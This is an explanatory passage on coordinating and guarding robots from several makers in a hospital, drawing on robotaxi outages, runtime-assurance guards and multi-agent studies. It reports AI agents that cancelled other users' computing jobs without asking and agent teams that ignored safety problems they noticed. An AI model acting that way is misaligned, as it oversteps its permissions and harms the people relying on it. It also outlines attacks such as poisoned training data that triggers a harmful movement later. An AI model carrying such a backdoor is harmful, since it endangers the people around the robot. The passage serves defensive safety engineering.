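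The fetching robot also needs a ranking of commands and a way to report which one it obeyed. A workable ranking puts the bumper and emergency stop first, then a nurse's "pause", then the fleet manager. If the fleet manager orders a paused robot out of a corridor, the robot should stay and report why. Otherwise, the fleet manager may list the corridor as clear and send another robot into it. A fixed ranking will sometimes be wrong, as in a fire, when clearing the corridor matters more than a nurse's pause unless her hand is still in the tray.

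### Deadlock

Suppose the fetching robot rides the lift to the ground floor, where the cleaning robot is waiting outside the doors to go up. The cleaning robot won't move until the lift is empty, but it is blocking the fetching robot's way out.

In 1971, Edward Coffman and colleagues set out four conditions for deadlock in computer programs: only one party at a time can use a resource, each party holds one resource while waiting for another, nobody can take a resource away, and the parties wait for each other in a circle. Removing any one condition prevents deadlock. The lift car has room for only one robot, so the hospital can't remove the first condition and has to remove one of the others. It could let the fleet manager order the cleaning robot to back away. Or it could make every robot reserve the floor space outside its exit before it enters the lift. The cleaning robot then couldn't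 wait there, but other robots would have to keep out of the space for the whole ride, and a visitor's trolley could still block it.

Safety functions can create deadlocks. If two robots meet in a corridor and each stops whenever something is within a metre, neither will move again without help. Hugues and Cancila warn that badly integrated safety mechanisms can produce faulty behaviour.

Well-documented deadlocks between robots from different makers are hard to find. The closest public example involves a single maker. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed that some of the Waymo cars that stalled in San Francisco in December 2025 were blocking other Waymo cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and the remote assistants treat each car as independent.

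The opposite error occurs when machines enter the same space although one of them should have waited. A fire at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, looks like such a case. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes the fire to a collision between three robots on the grid where they collect groceries, but doesn't say whether a traffic-control error, a mechanical fault or something else caused the collision. The company puts the damage at less than 1% of the grid, but about 800 staff had to leave the building, and London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) reports that around 100 firefighters needed more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control.

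### Feedback between controllers

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. When one car corrects its gap, the car behind reacts to that correction. In 2021 George Gunter and colleagues published tests of seven car models with this feature and concluded that all seven would amplify a disturbance as it passed down a line of similar cars.

If each car slows by 20% more than the one in front, a 5-kilometre-per-hour slowdown grows to 5 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 31 kilometres per hour by the tenth car behind. A test with only two cars might not reveal the danger, because the second car would slow by 6 kilometres per hour instead of 5, which looks harmless.

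Two robots can get into a similar loop in a corridor. The fetching robot steers left to avoid the cleaning robot, which has just steered to the same side. Both then switch sides and block each other again. People do this too, but they usually end it with a gesture. A rule that every robot passes on the right would prevent the loop if both makers adopted it and the right-hand side were clear.

### Common-cause failure

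At about 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports of robotaxis stopping in traffic. The Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes passengers who were afraid to get out in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. More than 100 cars stopped, all belonging to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system malfunction".

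According to ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop where they were, and other vehicles hit some of them from behind. One passenger said customer service had blamed a network fault. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Baidu had still not published a cause by early September, when the service had partly restarted in the suburbs, according to FintecDaily's report on the restart (2026).

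If the explanation is right, each car's response to losing its connection was defensible on its own. One stopped car is a nuisance, but a hundred can close a ring road. An analysis that assumed the cars stop independently would have put the chance of a hundred stopping at once at practically zero.

Copies of the same software can also cause problems by all making the same choice, even when none of them is faulty. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine AI agents that chose between services of limited capacity. Groups wasted less of that capacity when each agent received a different number in its input than when all nine received the same one. The experiment involved no robots, but five robots fetching items could easily all queue outside lift A if they each received the message "lift A is free".

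### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off traffic signals across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there, and just over 800 of them entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requested confirmation that a backlog formed, and cars waiting at junctions for answers added to the congestion.

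The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports 1,593 stoppages, citing data Waymo gave the state regulator. That is roughly one for every four or five dark traffic signals crossed, although some cars stopped more than once and some may have stopped elsewhere. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., according to Mass Transit's account of the mayor's messages (2026).

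At a city hearing in March, Waymo representatives said that the company had kept operating so that passengers could finish their trips, and that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. According to a summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. The cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire.

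The blackout also produced a feedback loop. The fire stalled the cars, and a stalled car delayed firefighters on their way to the fire. A delay of a few minutes probably made little difference to an outage that lasted for days, but it might matter in an earthquake, when there are many fires at once.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that experts initially suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo instead cites overload. Both could have contributed, but overload fits the long waits on the hotline better.

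Waymo has since sent its cars software that accounts for regional power cuts, so they cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. It has also given hotline staff more training and begun to sort problems by urgency. At the hearing, its representatives declined to say how long the stalled cars had obstructed traffic or when the company would have more capacity to respond. Without those answers, the city can't tell how well the system would work in a larger emergency.

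### How a queue gets out of hand

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Twelve helpers who spend 30 seconds on each request can answer

12 × 3,600/30 = 1,440 requests an hour.

If 800 cars each make three requests an hour, 2,400 requests arrive every hour. At 1,440 answers an hour, the backlog grows by 960 an hour and reaches 480 after half an hour. The next car to ask will then wait 480/1,440 of an hour, or 20 minutes.

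This model assumes that waiting cars keep sending new requests at the normal rate, but a car that is standing still doesn't reach any more dark signals. With B cars waiting, only 800 − B can make new requests, so the backlog changes at a rate of

3(800 − B) − 1,440 per hour.

The queue then reaches about 250 after half an hour. It levels off at 320, a wait of about 13 minutes, only because 40% of the fleet has stopped moving.

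The model also leaves out the obstruction that stalled cars cause. Suppose blocked junctions make the remaining cars request help six times an hour instead of three. The backlog then levels off at 560, and the wait rises to 23 minutes. Both would be worse if cars repeated unanswered requests or if helpers needed longer for confusing scenes. A first-come, first-served queue can also leave a car that is blocking a fire engine waiting behind dozens that block no one. Smith suspects that poor queue management of this kind is common in the industry.

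The real figures don't fully explain what happened in San Francisco. At 30 seconds a request, Waymo's 70 or so remote assistants could handle about 8,400 requests an hour. Even one request for each of the 7,000 dark signals would have averaged only about 640 an hour over the 11 hours. The requests must have come in bursts or taken far longer than 30 seconds, or most of the assistants must have been busy with other cities.

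In the invented example, the company could prevent the backlog by having at least 20 helpers, limiting the area to 480 cars, or reducing requests to 1.8 per car per hour. Waymo's software update mainly reduces the number of requests. This is probably the cheapest solution and works immediately in every car, but it gives up some of the checking that the requests provided. A limit on cars would keep that checking and could take effect as soon as the queue starts to grow.

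### Other stoppages in 2026

Waymo's fleet ran into trouble several more times in California during 2026.

| Date | What happened | What is known about the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 July | About a dozen cars got stuck in San Francisco after the fireworks, and some ran out of battery | Crowds, heavy traffic and unexpected road closures |
| 5 November | Three cars drove into a construction zone on a freeway | No published technical finding |
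| 18 November | Cars stalled on flooded San Francisco streets, and Waymo paused the service | Heavy rain |
| 23 November | Waymo paused the service before a storm | A deliberate precaution |

SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) describes the July incident, which involved few Waymo cars. Ordinary drivers were in the same traffic jam.

The construction zone errors are more worrying because three cars made the same mistake in the same place, as one would expect if shared software misread the scene. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways and that the company suspended freeway rides in all its markets. Suspending rides in every market was sensible, because cars in Phoenix could have the same flaw as those in California.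 Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the construction zones.

Waymo changed its response to bad weather within a week. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* (2026) reports that on 18 November the company paused service only after its cars had begun to block streets. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that before the next storm, Waymo talked to the city for several days and stopped service at 4 a.m. Pausing in advance works for storms because they can be forecast, but it doesn't work for substation fires.

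### Traffic managers and message standards

A hospital that buys robots from several makers can connect them to one traffic manager. VDA 5050, a German industry standard, defines the messages for such connections. They carry job and status data between a central control system and mobile robots in warehouses and factories. Version 3.0, announced in April by the German car industry's association (VDA, 2026), is the first to account for robots that choose their own paths instead of following fixed routes.

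VDA 5050 makes it easier to connect a new robot, but it doesn't make the combination safe. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *What is the VDA 5050?* stresses that the standard is only a communication interface and that robots must still meet local safety standards. The standard itself, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), is non-binding and makes whoever applies it responsible for using it correctly. Correctly formatted messages can still send two robots to the same spot. And if each maker's robots keep their own control system, those systems can give conflicting orders.

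In Open-RMF, an open-source framework that also handles lifts and doors, each fleet posts its robots' planned routes and times to a shared schedule. When two routes conflict, the fleets' software generates alternatives until it finds a compatible set. The developers release Open-RMF for particular versions of ROS 2, so a hospital has to keep the versions it runs compatible.

How well this works depends on how much control each maker allows. The framework's manual distinguishes fleets that accept new routes, fleets that can only be paused and resumed, and fleets that only report their positions. It allows at most one position-only fleet in any shared space, because two could block each other with no way to move either. According to the manual, a fleet with no connection at all will probably cause deadlocks.

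The hospital's cleaning robot has no connection. Its maker could add one that reports the robot's position and accepts a "pause" command, which would let the fetching robot plan around it. The cleaning robot would still need a way to back out of the space in front of the lift. The connection would also introduce a new common cause of failure, since a crash of the traffic manager could affect both robots and the lift.

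### Sharing the lift

The traffic manager can control access to the lift with a lock, a record of which robot may currently use it. If the lock has no time limit, a robot that crashes while holding it keeps the other robots out until somebody intervenes. Suppose instead that the lock expires after two minutes, twice the usual length of a ride. If the first robot is still in the lift then, perhaps because a bed is blocking the doors, the manager will give the lift to a second robot anyway.

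An expired lock should therefore trigger a check of the lift car, for example with a camera or a floor sensor, before anyone else gets the lift. A robot also needs enough time left on its lock to enter. If entering takes 10 seconds and the robot's clock may differ from the manager's by 2 seconds, the robot shouldn't start to enter with less than 12 seconds left.

Right-of-way rules decide who gets the lock next. The hospital might put patients' beds first, then urgent medicines, then linen, then cleaning. On a busy day the cleaning robot might never get a turn, so its priority should rise the longer it waits, though never above that of urgent medicines.

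No rule helps if there are too many robots. If a lift can make 30 trips an hour and people need half of them, 15 are left for robots. If each robot needs six trips an hour, the lift can serve only two. A third robot would make everyone wait longer, and staff might start using the key switch to send robots away.

An update can introduce the same error into every robot at once, so it is safer to update one robot first and wait. If a new version fails on one trip in 200, one robot making 20 trips a day has a 10% chance of revealing the fault on the first day and about a 50% chance within a week. Updating one car first would not have revealed Waymo's backlog, which appeared only when hundreds of cars met dark traffic signals at the same time. During a staged update, old and new versions also share the corridors for a while and may interpret the same message differently.

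### What experiments with software agents add

Two recent studies measured coordination problems among AI agents sharing a task or a resource. These problems are hard to measure in a hospital. Both studies used software agents rather than robots, so they didn't cover physical collisions.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. These goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27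 people. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

Teams of agents made less safe choices than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did, equivalent to missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. Two other models showed gaps of about 35 points, and the remaining two showed hardly any. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task, so nobody can predict a team's behaviour from how capable or careful one agent is.

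Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check the finished system for safety problems, and when they noticed one, they more often ignored it or treated it as someone else's job. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and able to change any part of it.

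Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents with different users, which is closer to robots with different owners. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent that ran jobs from a shared computing budget too small for all of them. The figures below give the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result:

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
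| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent serving everyone | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, able to exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, no messages | 7% | 2% |

Direct messages helped a lot here, but not everywhere. In a simulated clinic where agents could read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without direct messages and 69.5% with them. Agents also became more passive in larger groups. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. By contrast, agents from some other models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without asking, several times per session. Those sessions usually produced more valuable work overall, even though some users lost their computing jobs.

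Clear priorities were often more useful than a central controller. In another setting, four agents competed to get software changes tested and merged before a deadline. Teams achieved about 80% of the best possible value, while a single agent serving everyone achieved about 92%. A team given the release manager's order of priority and a leader who dropped the last change reached 97%. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a leader. This result comes from only five runs per scenario, but it suggests that hospital robots could each keep their own maker's software if they all follow the same published order for using the lift.

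Someone still has to write that order and check the robots and lift together. The obvious choice is the integrator, the organisation that joins parts from several makers into one working system. A hospital that connects the machines itself is the integrator, perhaps without realising it. Unlike the safety lead in the software experiment, who could edit any file, a hospital engineer can't rewrite the lift maker's code, so before buying the machines the hospital would have to negotiate the right to demand changes.

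## Stopping a fault or attack from spreading

Even if the lift maker agrees to change its code, the hospital's machines will still have undiscovered faults, and its network may still be attacked. The hospital's engineers therefore also have to stop an error in one part of the system from causing a movement that hurts someone.

### How an error crosses the layers

Feng and colleagues trace three chains of events through their four layers. They offer these as illustrations, not as a complete classification.

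Chain A starts at a sensor, where an attacker's light pulse puts false points into a laser scan. The perception software then reports an obstacle that isn't there, and the robot brakes hard. Chain B starts in the middleware, where an intruder's program joins a network that doesn't check identities and sends a false speed command, which reaches the motors without passing through the planner. Chain C starts in the cloud, where someone adds contaminated examples to the training data or tampers with an update. The resulting model behaves normally until a particular scene triggers a harmful movement, perhaps months later.

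Accidents can follow the same paths:

| Chain | Deliberate start | Accidental start | Possible result for the fetching robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | False signal at the scanner | Glare, dirt or a knocked scanner | Brakes for nothing, or misses a person |
| B | Forged speed command | Unit mismatch or late message | Drives at 2 metres per second |
| C | Tampered training data or update | Mislabelled images or incompatible software versions | Confuses saline with disinfectant |

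The survey recommends authenticated messages against chain B and signed updates against chain C. These help against intruders, but not against mistakes from legitimate sources, such as the misleading "50" from the genuine planner or a faulty update that a manufacturer signs in good faith. A check on the result, such as a limit on how fast the wheels actually turn, works whether the cause is an attack or a mistake.

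These errors can be hard to notice. A person detector can have an excellent average score and still miss the one person in the robot's path. According to the survey, small delays can push a robot off course without triggering its fail-safes. The survey also describes an attack on industrial robots that altered the physical process while the monitoring data looked normal. A guard that relied on the robot's own status reports would have missed that attack, so guards need to take their own measurements.

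### A capable controller and a simple one

Runtime guards are simple, separately checked components that block or change unsafe commands during operation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces them with the rescue of an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This guard overrode a human pilot, but a guard can override an AI planner in the same way.

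A common design is the Simplex architecture, which *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. It has four parts:

| Part | Job | In the fetching robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complex controller | Does the task well, but nobody has proved it safe | Planner |
| Safety controller | Does little, but engineers have proved that it works | Straight-line braking |
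| Monitor | Tracks the machine's state and the proposed command | Separate distance and wheel-speed sensors |
| Switching rule | Determines which controller's command reaches the motors | Brake if the distance is too short |

The switching rule is the hardest part to design. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no controller can prevent from crashing. The guard therefore has to act while the machine is still in a recoverable state, meaning that the safety controller can still keep it safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule, which shrinks the set of recoverable states by the most that the machine's state can change in one time step. The fetching robot needs 17.5 centimetres to stop from 0.5 metres per second on a dry floor. It travels another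 2.5 centimetres between one command and the next, so its guard has to take over at 20 centimetres.

The designer also has to specify when the planner gets control back. An unlatched guard returns control as soon as the machine is safe again, which suits a robot that has braked for a passing trolley. A latched guard keeps control until a further condition is met, such as a technician's approval. Latching is better when the cause of the problem is unknown, because an unlatched guard could let a faulty planner repeat the same mistake every few seconds.

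The proof doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so the hospital can install a new planner every month without proving the guard again, provided the robot's brakes, weight and sensors stay the same. The proof does depend on a model of the robot, and a worn brake lining would be enough to make the real machine differ significantly from that model. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a significant difference invalidates the guarantee.

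*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the guard and the planner share a computer and it freezes, the robot loses both. Proving in advance that the safety controller is correct can also be difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace this proof. In one case study, neural-network controllers prevented collisions in groups of F-16s despite occasionally issuing unsafe commands.

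*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that giving each part its own guard can't ensure the safety of the whole system, because the parts interact. Suppose the fetching robot is holding a heavy box at arm's length when someone steps in front of it. The arm's guard freezes the arm to avoid hitting the person, the base's guard brakes hard, and the robot tips over. The paper connects the guards through interface contracts. The arm's contract could guarantee that the box stays close to the body whenever the base is moving, which the base's guard has to assume.

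### Slowing down before the last moment

A guard that waits until the last moment has to brake hard. A control barrier function slows the machine earlier and more gently. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define a safety margin h that is positive when the system is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. In its simplest form, their condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

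The margin may therefore shrink no faster than α times its current size, so the allowed rate falls as the margin gets smaller and reaches zero when the margin does.

Suppose the hospital lets the fetching robot drive at up to 1 metre per second in an empty storeroom. It is heading straight for a fixed shelf at distance d and must stay at least 0.5 metres away, so h = d − 0.5. The margin shrinks at the robot's speed v, which gives

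v ≤ α(d − 0.5).

With α = 1 per second and d = 1.5 metres, the robot may drive at up to 1.0 metre per second. At 1.0 metre from the shelf the limit is 0.5 metres per second, and at 0.6 metres it is 0.1. If someone pushes the robot to 0.4 metres, h is −0.1 and the robot has to back away at at least 0.1 metres per second, so it also needs a sensor at the rear. The guard doesn't change commands within the limit, and it replaces any other command with the nearest one that satisfies the condition.

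Old data makes this limit too high. If the distance reading is 0.3 seconds old and the robot has been moving at 1.0 metre per second, the shelf is now 1.2 metres away and the limit should be 0.7 metres per second. A guard using the old reading would still allow 1.0 metre per second. The guard should subtract the distance travelled since the measurement from the reading, then calculate the limit.

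The brakes also have to be strong enough for the chosen α. To follow the limit, the robot must decelerate at αv, which is 1 metre per second squared at the start of this example. That is the fetching robot's maximum deceleration on a dry floor. On a wet floor the maximum is half that, so the robot needs 1 metre to stop from 1.0 metre per second. With the old distance reading it has only 0.7 metres, so it would stop 20 centimetres from the shelf instead of 50. Setting α to 0.5 per second would fix this but halve the speed limit everywhere.

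The condition is much stricter when a person is moving. If a nurse were walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second in place of the shelf, the robot would have to reverse at 0.6 metres per second. In a corridor the robot therefore has to start slowing much further away, as the separation distances for moving people also require.

With the dry-floor braking and no delay, a last-moment guard would allow 1.4 metres per second at the point where the barrier function allows 1.0. The gentler guard slows the machine, but people may prefer it when they share control. In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) had 83 people drive in a realistic racing simulator. A smooth barrier-based guard improved safety and satisfaction compared with no assistance, without making drivers feel less in control. It was also at least as robust as a conventional last-moment guard, and drivers found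 it more comfortable and felt more in control. People in a simulator may tolerate more or less interference than nurses would, but abrupt corrections are likely to surprise both.

Shared control also affects where the guard should go. Suppose a person steering the robot remotely tries to pass a post in the corridor on the left, while the robot's own software steers to the right. If the robot averages the two commands, it drives into the post. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) applies barrier functions after this kind of blending. In simulation and a virtual-reality study, this reduced the time robots spent violating the safety limits and kept them further from obstacles. The fetching robot's guard should also sit as close to the motors as possible, because a guard at the planner's output would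 interpret "50" as 50 centimetres per second, a slow walk, and let it through.

### Whether to guard the AI or trust it

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that engineers should trust AI components as little as possible and surround them with simpler guards. For cars and aircraft, they put the acceptable rate of fatal accidents at around one in a billion. Testing alone can't establish such a low rate, so engineers normally also rely on a detailed understanding of how the system works. Nobody has that understanding of a neural network with millions of learned weights. Under the opposing approach, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to justify confidence in the AI itself through careful training, testing and internal restrictions.

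The main objection to relying on guards is that they also need perception, as plan checks for language-driven robots do, and they fail if they don't detect a pedestrian. In some systems, simple sensors are enough. A conventional navigation system can keep an AI-controlled drone inside a permitted area, and a shuttle bus on its own track hardly needs to recognise pedestrians. A self-driving car on a city street must recognise them, so its guard needs more than simple sensors.

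In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a woman walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle, "other" and "unknown", so it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that checked only for something solid ahead wouldn't have needed to classify her. But it would also brake hard for an empty cardboard box, and the car behind might not stop in time. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that emergency braking is crude and doesn't address every hazard.

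Nuclear power plants offer a partial answer, with three layers of protection. The normal control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if conditions drift towards the edge of the safe range, and a shutdown system takes over if both fail. Engineers need very strong evidence only for the shutdown system, but the limitation system makes shutdowns rarer. A car could have a similar middle layer that uses AI. If it detected an unidentified object far ahead, it would change lanes early, so the crude emergency brake would rarely be needed.

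Engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates of such layers, because some scenes are hard for every system to interpret, just as the same glare can mislead two remote helpers. Bloomfield and Rushby add that no feasible test can confirm that the layers fail independently.

For the fetching robot, the case for guarding is strong where the danger is speed or contact, because a bumper and a wheel-speed limiter need no AI. The case is weaker where safety depends on judgement. No simple sensor can tell whether a patient who says "just leave it there" will be able to reach the medicine, so the hospital needs an AI that judges this well. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many systems need both approaches, but they oppose counting good training as proof that failures will be rare enough, and on current evidence they are right.

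### Guarding the loop between a person and an AI

The guards described so far mostly predict physical events. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) extends the idea to harm that develops through an exchange between a person and an AI. In its example, a child who is home alone asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. "Take a bowl" is harmless advice in itself, but the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. A safety filter would predict this and change the advice to "take a microwave-safe bowl".

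Their filter has three parts. A fallback policy tries only to avoid harm. A monitor predicts whether the fallback policy could still prevent harm after the AI's proposed action. An intervention scheme allows the action if it passes this test and otherwise replaces it. To find the best fallback, Bajcsy and Fisac treat the exchange as a game against the worst behaviour the designers consider possible:

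V(z) = max over AI strategies, min over human behaviours, of the smallest margin ℓ reached at any time.

Here z is the AI's internal representation of the situation, and ℓ measures how far that situation is from harm. If V(z) is at least zero, the AI has some strategy that avoids harm whatever the person does within the permitted range. They prove that if the monitor judges the fallback safe at the start, the filtered system will avoid harm whatever the AI's normal policy proposes.

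The theorem makes the demanding assumptions that the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback will work and that people stay within the range of behaviour the designers allowed for. If Waymo's engineers had used such a filter in Austin but assumed that remote agents always recognise a school bus, the guarantee wouldn't have covered the agent's wrong answer. The theorem also defines harm by the AI's own assessment, so it proves only that the AI will never judge that harm has occurred, not that nobody will get hurt. Bajcsy and Fisac expect learned filters to offer only statistical assurance for the foreseeable future, which leaves room for very rare but catastrophic failures.

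Both later helped test the idea. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained guards for language models on the consequences of the models' actions, such as collisions and bankruptcies, instead of on labelled examples of unsafe text. In simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, the guards detected danger more reliably than existing ones and replaced unsafe actions with safer ones without reducing task performance. The same guard could also protect different language models without access to their internals. This is good evidence that the method can work in simple worlds where failure is clearly defined. Simulations can't show how real people respond when a guard changes the advice they receive.

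### Detecting unplanned use in insulin delivery

These guarantees depend on how people behave, so it would help to detect when someone departs from the expected use. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) tried this with automated insulin delivery for people with type 1 diabetes. A sensor measures glucose under the skin, and a controller adjusts a pump every five minutes. The patient is supposed to announce each meal so that the pump can give an extra dose. If the patient forgets, blood glucose can rise dangerously high even though every device is working.

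The researchers used data from an earlier trial that 12 patients had completed, but only five had enough recorded snacks. The patients had taken no extra insulin for these snacks, so the snacks could stand in for unannounced meals. For each snack, the researchers took the glucose and insulin readings from 30 minutes before it to two hours after, and used the following two and a half hours as the "no meal" comparison. They converted the relation between glucose and insulin into greyscale images and trained a separate neural network for each patient to tell the snack periods from the "no meal" periods.

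| Patient | Snacks | Images per class | Accuracy | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11 | 310 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 11 | 290 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 18 | 530 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 7 | 210 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 8 | 215 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The classes were the same size, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.50. The F1 score combines the share of meal alarms that are correct with the share of meals detected. A program that always answered "meal" would have an F1 score of about 0.67, higher than that of any of the five networks. Even the networks' results may be too favourable, because each snack produced nearly 30 images and the paper doesn't specify whether images of the same snack appeared in both the training and the test data.

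These numbers are far too low for everyday use, although Ngabonziza and colleagues call the method promising. Suppose a detector is right 64% of the time, and a day contains one unannounced meal and eight similar periods without one. It would miss the meal about one day in three and raise about three false alarms a day. Giving insulin automatically after each alarm would be dangerous, since insulin without food can cause severe low blood sugar. The pump could instead display the question "Have you eaten?", but with so many false alarms, many patients would soon stop answering.

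### Choosing a fallback state

Once a guard detects a problem, it must put the machine into a fallback state, and stopping isn't always the right one. Hobbs and colleagues point out that an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback may be to circle in clear airspace, while a spacecraft may use a safe orbit. For software, refusing a request is the equivalent of stopping. Pandya and colleagues note that an AI can cause a crash by refusing to steer when a car is heading for an obstacle at high speed.

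A good fallback state is one the machine can reach with whatever still works and then hold until help arrives. It also has to be acceptable if every machine enters it at once, unlike the response that left Baidu's robotaxis standing in traffic in Wuhan. For some of the systems discussed so far, the choices might be:

| Situation | Harm from simply stopping | Better fallback | What must still work |
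| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot loses its link in a wide corridor | Usually none | Stop | Brakes |
| Robot is halfway out of a lift during a fire alarm | Blocks the doors | Creep one metre forward, then stop | Wheels, scanner, bumper |
| Robot's arm is trapping a hand | Hand stays trapped | Release the joints, with springs carrying the arm's weight | Joint release |
| Insulin controller fails | Blood glucose rises over several hours | Deliver the patient's preset background dose and sound an alarm | Pump, alarm |

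The last column often leads to a second fallback. If the scanner has failed, the robot can't safely creep out of the lift, so it should release its brakes and sound an alarm so that someone can push it. The insulin pump's fallback, the background dose, could also be too much if the patient's glucose was already low when the controller failed, so the pump should pause while the sensor shows low glucose.

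The planner has to keep a fallback available before anything goes wrong. Hobbs and colleagues describe a check that simulates the fallback manoeuvre in advance to confirm that the whole path is safe and ends in a state where the machine can remain. In the lift example, the robot shouldn't start to leave until it has a free metre of floor beyond the doors. It will sometimes hold up the lift when the people in its way would have stepped aside, but it won't get stuck in the doorway behind them.

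### Where safety and security conflict

Feng and colleagues warn that encryption, authentication and inspection can add delays that are dangerous in real-time control. If checking the sender of a stop command takes 0.2 seconds, the gap between the fetching robot and a nurse walking towards it closes by another 42 centimetres in that time. But if robots obey every stop command without checking, anyone who gets onto the hospital's network can halt every robot in the building.

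A safety team working alone might remove the check, and a security team might require it for every message. In a joint analysis, both teams go through the same list of commands and consider what happens if each one is late and what happens if it is forged:

| Command | If late or lost | If forged | Joint decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | Robot may hit someone | Robot halts, perhaps in a bad place | Obey at once, then check the sender |
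| Resume driving | Delivery is late | Robot moves while a nurse's hand is in the tray | Check the sender before moving |
| Open the drug drawer | Patient waits | Someone steals the drugs | Check first; pharmacist keeps a key |
| Install an update | Known flaw remains | All robots run harmful software | Check the signature, then try it on one parked robot |

This works because stopping and starting carry different risks. If the check on a stop command fails, the robot should stay stopped and alert staff, who can release it after looking around it. An attacker could still send false stops repeatedly. The hospital can reduce the harm by treating a network stop as an order to enter the right fallback state, so a robot in a lift doorway would clear the doorway before stopping. The red button on the robot's body must stop it immediately wherever it is, because the person pressing it may have a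 foot under the wheel. That button should have its own wiring and need no authentication.

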